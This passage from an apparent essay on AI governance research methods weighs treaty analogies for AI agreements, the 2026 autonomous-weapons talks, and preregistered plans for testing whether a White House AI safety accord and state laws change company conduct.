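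The weak point is how researchers score military value, since the score must not depend on whether states gave up the weapon. They could base it on staff papers written before the agreement. "Restraint" also implies that states would otherwise have pursued the weapon, but an army that had little use for blinding lasers would have left them alone without a ban. Scharre and Lamberth concede that most successful bans cover weapons that aren't particularly effective, so some of those bans may have had little effect on what states did.

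### Is verification essential?

The lesson of most interest to people designing AI agreements is Wasil and colleagues' finding that verification mechanisms are "essential". They contrast the IAEA, START and the chemical weapons body, which have inspection powers, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none. The Soviet Union broke that convention through its secret Biopreparat programme, which ran from 1973 to 1991, employed over 50,000 people and stockpiled pathogens, including anthrax and smallpox.

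A first check is whether the five cases vary enough to support the claim.

| Arrangement | Formal inspections | Violation or dispute | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Yes | Iran's secret nuclear work | An Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002 |
| START treaties | Yes | Russia stopped inspections, then suspended the treaty | Russia acted openly |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Syria kept using chemical weapons | International investigations |
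| Wassenaar Arrangement | No | Russia blocked updates to the control lists | Other members could see it |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | The Soviet programme | Defectors revealed it from 1989 |

Three of the five arrangements have inspections and two don't, so the suspected cause varies. But the outcome is the same in all five, because the researchers looked for an instance of non-compliance in each case and found one every time. All five also came into existence, so the sample leaves out any arrangements that negotiators abandoned because they couldn't agree on checks.

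Inspections also do badly if the outcome is detection, since outsiders or insiders exposed both of the secret programmes in the table. But inspections made a difference in Iran after the exposure. IAEA inspectors found Iran in breach, the agency reported it to the UN Security Council, and sanctions and then a negotiated deal followed. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectorate to send. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that inspections can turn an accusation into a finding that other governments can act on.

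It is also unclear whether inspections would have caught Biopreparat. The United States rejected a verification protocol for the convention in 2001, and Wasil and colleagues give two reasons. In their account of the case, American officials thought the protocol would still let a cheater hide work in undeclared facilities. In their lessons, they write that the United States was protecting proprietary information. If the protocol was too weak, biological work may be too easy to hide for inspections to help much. If company secrets were the obstacle, inspections might have worked, but governments wouldn't accept the risk to those secrets. An AI agreement could run into either problem.

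Scharre and Lamberth list the modern ban on biological weapons among the most successful agreements, even though some states have violated it. Neither that ban nor the one on blinding lasers has an inspectorate, so formal inspections aren't necessary for success as they define it. They do think states need some way to check on each other, but it can be ordinary intelligence gathering. "Essential" is therefore too strong a word for inspections. If it refers to any way of knowing, governments with spies and satellites often meet that requirement without a treaty.

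### Mutual interest as a rival explanation

Governments that both want an agreement to hold have less reason to cheat or to refuse inspections, so mutual interest could produce both verification and success. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty this way. In their account, the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

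Invented figures for 32 agreements show how misleading this could be.

| | Verified agreements that succeeded | Unverified agreements that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Strong mutual interest | 9 of 12 | 3 of 4 |
| Weak mutual interest | 1 of 4 | 3 of 12 |
| All | 10 of 16 (63%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |

Verified agreements succeed 25 percentage points more often overall, but the whole gap arises because states with a strong mutual interest accept inspections more often. Agreements succeed 75% of the time when mutual interest is strong and 25% of the time when it is weak, whether or not anyone inspects. Wasil and colleagues didn't ask about mutual interest, so their study can't rule out this explanation.

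Their case material allows a partial test, because in two of the cases either inspections or interests changed while the other did not. The 2015 deal with Iran took effect in 2016, and IAEA reports confirmed that Iran was complying. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran kept to the deal at first, then reduced its compliance as the sanctions tightened. Inspections continued, so they can't explain the change, but the benefit Iran got from complying had fallen.

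The other case is New START, the most recent of the START treaties. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended the treaty six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Relations broke down first and inspections ended as a result, as the mutual-interest explanation predicts. Both governments said they would still respect the limits on warheads, though this was hard to confirm without inspections.

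Agreements may also require both shared interest and verification. Two governments can both prefer mutual restraint and still fail to agree because each fears the other will cheat. To tell whether interest, verification, or the combination matters, researchers would need to study cases where interest was strong but inspection was impossible, along with failed proposals, which a study of existing treaties leaves out.

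### Why the Baruch Plan failed

AI researchers discuss the Baruch Plan more than any other failed proposal. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations on behalf of the United States. An international body would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear weapons and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

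Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan in 2021 for lessons on controlling powerful technologies. As Hatz summarises their account, early support eroded because of Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. Boudreaux and colleagues instead stress that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Stalin may also have wanted a bomb whatever the terms.

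| Explanation | What the records should contain if it is right | Could a different plan have succeeded? |
|---|---|---|
| Cold War tensions | Soviet officials losing interest after quarrels unrelated to the bomb | Perhaps, if offered earlier |
| Sovereignty | Objections to any foreign control on Soviet soil | Only with weaker controls |
| Secrecy | Officials who could have found a compromise being kept out of the planning | Perhaps |
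| American politics | Terms made harsher to satisfy critics at home | Yes, with milder terms |
| American dominance | Demands that the United States give up its weapons first | Yes, with the steps in another order |
| Stalin wanted a bomb anyway | Instructions to stall, written before the terms were known | No |

Several of these explanations could be true together, and the best-known evidence doesn't show which are. The Soviet Union answered the Baruch Plan within days, proposing to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and settle the controls later. A government that feared being locked into second place might have made that proposal, and so might one playing for time. The Soviet bomb programme began during the war, so the explanation that Stalin intended to build a bomb passes a hoop test. Still, he might have kept the programme as insurance while remaining open to a deal. The negotiators'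 instructions from before June 1946 would be the most useful documents.

Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe themselves warn about relying on one case and about bias in the historical record. The bias probably favours explanations centred on the United States. American officials left memos and memoirs, while Stalin decided such matters within a small circle whose archives opened late and only in part. Secrecy and domestic politics in Washington are easy to document, so they may look more important than they were.

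Researchers can still apply some lessons to AI. A rival that expects to catch up has good reason to reject a plan that freezes the leader's advantage, such as an American proposal to halt AI development while American companies were ahead. This lesson doesn't depend much on which explanation of 1946 is right, since a Soviet Union set on building its own bomb would also have refused a freeze. The explanations differ on whether a fairer offer would have helped.

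The lesson about timing transfers less well to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe write that from 1944 to 1951, proposals that would normally look naive got a serious hearing because of the bomb's spectacular impact and a sense of international crisis. Several authors in Hatz's review note that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to create a consensus about its risks. Without such a shock, similar proposals may not get a serious hearing in the early years of AI.

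A lesson can also transfer because the new case is harder than the old one. The philosopher Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got past the security around the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, and concluded that an AI project couldn't count on secrecy to keep rivals far behind while it worked on safety. Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, was a most-likely case for secrecy, so if secrecy failed there, a commercial laboratory with weaker security should expect no better.

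### Differences that matter and differences that don't

Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology made of software and built mostly by private companies, that it changes quickly, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful even if the two technologies aren't closely alike. In Hatz's view, it supplies concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage to AI infrastructure deters rivals from seeking dominance. Hatz also argues that the analogy makes radical proposals easier to discuss, and that differences between the technologies can show why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

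The reply works for concepts and radical proposals because they don't depend on a causal claim, but warnings do. Someone who says that an IAEA for AI would fail because AI is software assumes that the IAEA works because uranium is physical, and that AI offers nothing physical to inspect. Mauricio Baker (2023) disputes the second assumption, arguing that inspectors could focus on chips, which would make the problem no harder than those nuclear inspectors have handled. Sastry and colleagues (2024) answer in part that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that nuclear technology has no close parallel to the release of a model's weights. This disagreement concerns particular links in a causal chain, so researchers could settle some of it by testing how well inspectors can find and count chips.

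Each difference that critics cite matters only if it removes something an agreement needs. Researchers can also look beyond nuclear weapons to see how governments dealt with such differences.

| Difference | What it makes harder | Agreement that faced something similar |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | States give up more by accepting limits | Chemical Weapons Convention, which leaves peaceful chemistry free |
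| Software | States can't easily check on each other | Biological Weapons Convention, since a laboratory is easy to hide |
| Privately built | Governments have to control companies to keep their promises | Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit private plants |

The critics' points partly support studying chemical and biological agreements more and nuclear ones less. Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study shows how to learn more from the nuclear cases too. It compares occasions when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia or China with occasions when it failed to, and finds that sharing complex technologies requires more trust because it exposes sensitive information. This finding is much easier to apply to AI than a verdict on whether nuclear cooperation worked, because it specifies which technologies require more trust to share.

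### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

AI has one long-running case of its own. Since 2013, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, have discussed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. On November 21, 2026, they gave a group of government experts two years to write rules for these weapons. The talks cover how armies use weapons, whereas an agreement on frontier AI would cover how companies develop general-purpose models. So although both concern AI, a researcher would need to check whether the same mechanism and conditions apply to frontier AI, as with the other technologies.

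Even the outcome is hard to code, because assessments of it differ. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss government called the conference's outcome a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted that there was no mandate to negotiate binding rules (statement in ICRC, 2026). Assessments also differed in September, when the expert group agreed on a report. Diemer's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) presented the agreement as a first success for the UN, while Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the report as heavily watered down.

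As with the EU's deal, whether this is progress depends on the baseline. The convention's members asked the experts in 2021 to "elaborate" possible measures, and in 2023 to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument. The new task is to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal force remains undecided. That is a small step forward from the 2023 task but a retreat from the draft under discussion in October 2026.

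*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes that October draft, and Løvold's later article follows the wording through the final week.

| Date in 2026 | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| October 23 | Negotiate a draft protocol, to be finished by 2028 |
| November 19, evening | Every operative part in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
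| November 20, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Night of November 20 | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| November 21, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| November 21, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, so his account of motives deserves some caution. The drafts are better evidence. They show treaty supporters giving up one element after another until nothing remained that Russia objected to. Løvold reports that Russia's delegation said it had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind, which would explain why that word was the last obstacle.

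Vote counts don't suggest that a surge in support led the members to agree to more in 2026 than in 2023. In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution urging the convention to begin negotiations on an instrument, with five against and nine abstaining. In 2023, 152 had already voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on these weapons, though the texts differed, so the comparison is rough. The later vote also overstates support for binding rules, because "an instrument" need not be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that backed a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

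Battlefield use is another possible cause. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) reports campaigners' claims that armies have already tested or used such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. Such use should have made the talks more urgent, but it also shows the weapons' military value, which according to Scharre and Lamberth makes states more reluctant to give them up. It could have affected the outcome in either direction, and neither Løvold nor Stanciuc links it to a change in the text.

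The deadline is the better-supported explanation for the timing. The convention holds a review conference about every five years, and this one had to decide what the experts would do next. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico, in an article Stanciuc cites, that supporters of binding rules softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The opponents' position therefore probably changed little. They accepted a text that required them to give up almost nothing, since the new instrument also needs consensus, so either Russia or the United States can still block it.

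Russia's open refusal makes it hard to know what other states would have done. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Once Russia had objected, none of these states needed to use a veto. The United States had voted against the October resolution, so it would probably have blocked a treaty mandate if Russia hadn't, but the record of the final night isn't enough to confirm this.

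The effect of the consensus rule is the finding most likely to carry over to frontier AI. If each of 128 governments independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸). With three governments, the figure is 97%. Scharre and Lamberth also expect agreements to be easier when few states have to join. Frontier AI developers are concentrated in a handful of countries, whereas many armies can build or buy autonomous drones, so in this respect a limit on frontier AI should be easier to negotiate than one on drones, at least outside a body that includes everyone.

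Agreements among a small group have a different weakness, as the START treaties illustrate. An agreement between the United States and China would need no one else's consent, but a dispute unrelated to AI could end it.

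## Fixing predictions before the outcome is known

Anyone who studies the Baruch Plan or the veto of SB 1047 already knows the outcome, and that knowledge changes how they interpret the documents. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told some groups how it had ended, with a different ending for each group. People tended to rate the ending they were given as more likely than did readers who were given none.

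The same thing can happen in a case study. Newsom's office helped to refine SB 53, and because he signed the bill, that help looks like a step towards the signature. If he had vetoed the bill, it would look like a failed attempt to rescue it. A researcher who keeps only the events that lead to the known outcome makes that outcome seem inevitable.

Jacobs (2019), in *Of Bias and Blind Selection*, reviewed 58 qualitative and mixed-method articles that leading journals published in 2015. None reported that its main hypothesis had failed, and only one drew attention to an observation that counted against its conclusions. Even if each hypothesis had a 95% chance of passing, all 58 would pass only about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁸). Jacobs blames researchers for reporting the tests that worked, and editors and reviewers for preferring strong results. Reviewers also seem to prefer studies that test hypotheses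 to exploratory ones, which gives authors a reason to present an explanation they found during the research as one they had predicted.

Searching many documents makes a chance match likely, as does trying many conditions in a truth table. Suppose a law had no effect on a company, but each company document has a 5% chance of containing a passage that seems to show an effect. A researcher who reads 20 documents has a 64% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the researcher names two documents in advance and counts only those, the chance falls to 10%.

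Preregistration means publishing a dated record of the questions, predictions and planned analysis before seeing the evidence. The Center for Open Science explains that this lets readers distinguish the findings the researcher expected from the surprises. AI governance suits the method unusually well because several laws and promises have future deadlines.

According to Jacobs, a plan is more credible when the researcher could not yet have seen the evidence, the new evidence is independent of the old, and the predictions are precise. A company statement in January that repeats one from September is not independent evidence. The prediction "the company will take safety more seriously" is imprecise because it fits almost any result, whereas "the company will sign its first audit contract after September 29" could turn out to be false.

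Researchers can register predictions about past events if they have not yet seen the evidence. For example, a researcher who has requested the German economy ministry's papers on the EU AI Act could register predictions about their contents before they arrive.

### What the plan contains

Piñeiro and Rosenblatt (2016), in *Pre-Analysis Plans for Qualitative Research*, adapted the plans that experimenters register. Their version is like an ordinary research design, but it is public and commits the researcher to a particular analysis. The table outlines one for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six AI companies promised internal safety teams and outside audits.

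| Part | Entry for the accord |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the accord change how any signatory tests, secures or releases its models? |
| Cases | The six signatories, with Amazon and Microsoft, which have safety frameworks but did not sign, for comparison |
| Explanations | It changed conduct; it gave existing practice a new label; it was empty |
| Predicted evidence | What each explanation implies by each date, and what would count against it |
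| Sources | Company announcements, framework change logs, archived web pages, audit summaries, interviews |
| Interviews | Draft questions, and a list of the roles to approach at companies, audit firms and the White House |
| Revisions | Keep the old text, date each change, and say what prompted it and what evidence the researcher had already seen |

Many qualitative researchers object that they can't fix their predictions in advance. They learn which questions are important by reading documents and talking to people, and a rigid plan could make them ignore whatever they didn't expect. Piñeiro and Rosenblatt accept that much of the value of qualitative work comes from moving back and forth between theory and evidence. They propose a plan in two parts, one setting out the theory before fieldwork begins and the other recording how, when and why it changed.

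The accord shows why such a log is necessary. The September text gave no dates, so a plan registered in October couldn't have included any. After the White House announced deadlines on December 3, a researcher could have added an entry the next day saying that the plan now had fixed dates, that no prediction had changed, and that no company had yet named an auditor under the accord. That entry would not harm the study, but one in February that dropped a failed prediction would be a warning sign to readers.

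The reply works only if researchers write the entries at the time, and a log can't prove that they hadn't looked at the evidence first. Jacobs treats credibility as a matter of degree and considers even an imperfect plan better than none. Journals can go further by reviewing a study before its results are in. Reviewers would then judge how much they expect to learn from the test, whatever the result.

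### The accord and its deadlines

On September 29, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord with President Trump. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company voluntarily committed to four layers of protection: controls that monitor its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator to do the same, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

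*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies later accepted. They are to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31, and set minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies say only that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by January 31, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

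The plan has to record what each company was already doing. Two weeks before the signing, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test models, prompted by a July essay by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. A September 28 baseline could therefore miss changes that companies made in anticipation of new rules. A second baseline at the end of June would catch them.

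| Check on | Sources | If the accord changes conduct | If it labels existing practice | If it is empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 8, 2027 | Announcements and job pages, compared with archived copies from June and September | Teams and audit contracts that began after September 29, with duties nobody had before | Existing teams and evaluators, now described as meeting the accord | No auditor named, or no announcement |
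| February 12, 2027 | Minimum standards, framework change logs, board committee charters | A standard that at least one company's earlier practice would have failed | Standards that restate each company's framework | No published standards and no sign of a committee meeting |
| July 30, 2027 | Audit summaries, reports on new models, interviews with auditors | An audit finding followed by a fix, a restriction or a delayed release | Audits that repeat tests the company already ran | No audit under way, or one too narrow to find a serious fault |

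If a company announces on December 31 that it has hired an auditor, we would learn little, because naming a firm takes little effort and a company might do it under any of the three explanations. The July check matters most but is the hardest to do. The accord sends auditors' reports to a board committee, so outsiders may never see them, and finding no report would be only weak evidence that the accord was empty. Researchers would therefore have to interview auditors.

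Some evidence will fit two columns unless the plan specifies in advance how to count it. OpenAI's pilot with METR and three other outside organisations began in November, after the signing. The plan could count the pilot as existing practice if talks about it began before September 29, and as new if they began later. If the researcher can't find out when the talks began, the pilot should count against whichever explanation the researcher favours. The plan also has to settle which company to follow, since reports of the signing name xAI and the December statement names SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies. Following whichever company trains the Grok models would avoid the problem.

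### Other reasons for the same changes

Even a new team with real powers might not be a result of the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the one-page pact as Washington's response to an alarming run of AI safety failures, which could have led companies to tighten their controls anyway. If the failures were the cause, the new controls should address what went wrong and should have been under discussion before September.

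European rules could also explain a new assurance team. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks companies to assign responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance (DG CNECT, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, so a new assurance team there would be somewhat better evidence that the accord had an effect than one at a company that did sign.

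Comparing the signatories with Amazon and Microsoft helps separate the accord's effect from causes that affect the whole industry. Six signatories with four layers each make 24 boxes. Suppose 14 were full at the baseline and 20 are full in February, a rise of 25 percentage points. If Amazon and Microsoft went from four of their eight boxes to five over the same period, a rise of 12.5 points, the accord would account for about half the signatories' gain, or three boxes. With only two comparison companies, one box more or fewer would change this estimate a great deal. Amazon and Microsoft may also copy the signatories, which would hide part of the accord's effect.

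Google and Meta were also among seven companies that had earlier made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some of these commitments called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would do the audits. A researcher could find out how many of the seven had hired an outside auditor a year later and use that share as a starting estimate for the new accord.

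### Indicators that companies can't easily game

Andrew Bennett points out that people who evaluate a policy can have an advantage over historians, because the policy's designers can name diagnostic indicators in advance. These are evidence that would show whether the policy works in the way they intended, and the designers can require the people running it to collect that evidence from the start. But he warns that designers may choose whatever is easy to measure, and that people who expect to be judged by an indicator may game it. The accord's deadlines track easily measured steps, such as forming a team and hiring an auditor, which a company can complete without making any model safer.

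Bennett's remedy is to choose indicators that nobody can meet without carrying out the policy faithfully. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, suggests several. The accord doesn't define who may audit or what independence requires, so an auditor could have helped design the controls it reviews, or could agree to leave the largest risks out of scope. Desai recommends disclosing business ties before the work starts, publishing what the audit excluded, and giving assessors enough access and the freedom to report bad news. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the items are still useful to researchers because each one can be checked.

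Companies can game findings too. If outsiders treat a critical audit as proof of rigour, an auditor and a client could agree to report a few small faults that the client was about to fix. A finding that hurt the company, such as one that postponed a release, is harder to fake. If indicators are very detailed, staff may have to choose between meeting them and doing what they think is safer. Bennett suggests consulting the people concerned and agreeing in advance on a way to change the indicators.

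Companies can also read a public plan to learn what the researcher will look for. Researchers can avoid this by registering the plan under embargo, which puts the date on record but keeps the text hidden until the last check.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which gives companies 72 hours to report incidents, takes effect on January 1, 2027. A researcher could register the prediction that companies will report incidents to New York faster in 2027 than they did to California in 2026.

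- If the law changes conduct, the usual gap between an incident and the report should fall from more than three days to three or less.
- If companies were already reporting within three days in 2026, the law labels existing practice.
- If incidents become public through journalists or victims but never appear in the companies' reports, the law is empty, at least on this point.

A company could formally meet the deadline by taking longer to decide that an event counts as an incident. The plan should therefore measure reporting time from the day of the event, not the day the company classified it. The researcher should also check how long the state's records will take to appear. If New York publishes only yearly totals, the researcher will have to file a records request for the dates, and could register the plan before the reply arrives.

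Illinois requires annual independent audits from 2028, which leaves all of 2027 to collect a baseline. The accord complicates the design because its signatories should have auditors already. If the Illinois law adds something, the 2028 audits should cover risks that the accord audits left out, and a large developer that didn't sign the accord should hire its first auditor. If a company gives the state the same report from the same firm under a new title, the law added little. Researchers should also state in the plan how they will handle a developer that opts for a federal standard instead, for example by ending the study of that company on the day it files the declaration.

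### Letting others check the evidence

A registered plan shows what a researcher expected, but readers also need to see how the researcher read each source. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, whom Piñeiro and Rosenblatt quote, argues that readers should be able to move directly between a claim and the source and analysis behind it. Researchers can make this possible by annotating each citation with the passage, where to find it, and why it supports the claim.

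For the claim that the accord lets companies use an evaluator who isn't an auditor, the note would quote the phrase "independent external auditor or evaluator" from the September text and link to a dated copy. It would add that the December statement mentions only an auditor, and that the researcher reads this as shorthand, not a stricter rule. A reader who thinks the White House tightened the promise could then see exactly where they disagree with the researcher. Dated copies matter here because the White House posted its December statement on X, where an account can delete it.

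Political scientists have argued for years about how much research transparency to require. The American Political Science Association's initiative on Data Access and Research Transparency (DART) asked scholars to share their evidence and explain how they drew conclusions from it, and in 2014 the editors of more than two dozen journals agreed to adopt such rules. The next year, more than a thousand political scientists signed a petition to delay them. Critics said that the rules suited statistical data sets, that preparing years of field notes for others to read would take too long, and that sharing interviews could put people at risk. Supporters said that without the rules, readers had to take case studies on trust. The association's qualitative researchers then organised the Qualitative Transparency Deliberations, a forum that Political Science Now describes as a debate about how best to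 promote transparency in qualitative research.

The critics' point about burden is weak for AI governance research that uses bills, frameworks and press statements, because anyone can copy and annotate them. They have a strong point about interviews, since perhaps only a few dozen people work on the accord at each signatory. Researchers can publish the questions and a short summary of each interview, and deposit the transcripts in an archive that screens requests for access. Some journals may accept a confidential check of the transcripts by an editor.

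Piñeiro and Rosenblatt advise naming the archive in the plan, within the limits of what each interviewee has agreed to. Researchers therefore need to ask for consent before the first interview, since people who have left a company may be hard to find later. They also shouldn't promise more secrecy than an archive can provide. Boston College recorded former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland on the understanding that each person's tapes would stay sealed until that person died, but in 2011 the US government subpoenaed some of them on behalf of the British authorities. Interviews in which employees describe safety failures at an AI company could also be subpoenaed if the company ends up in court.
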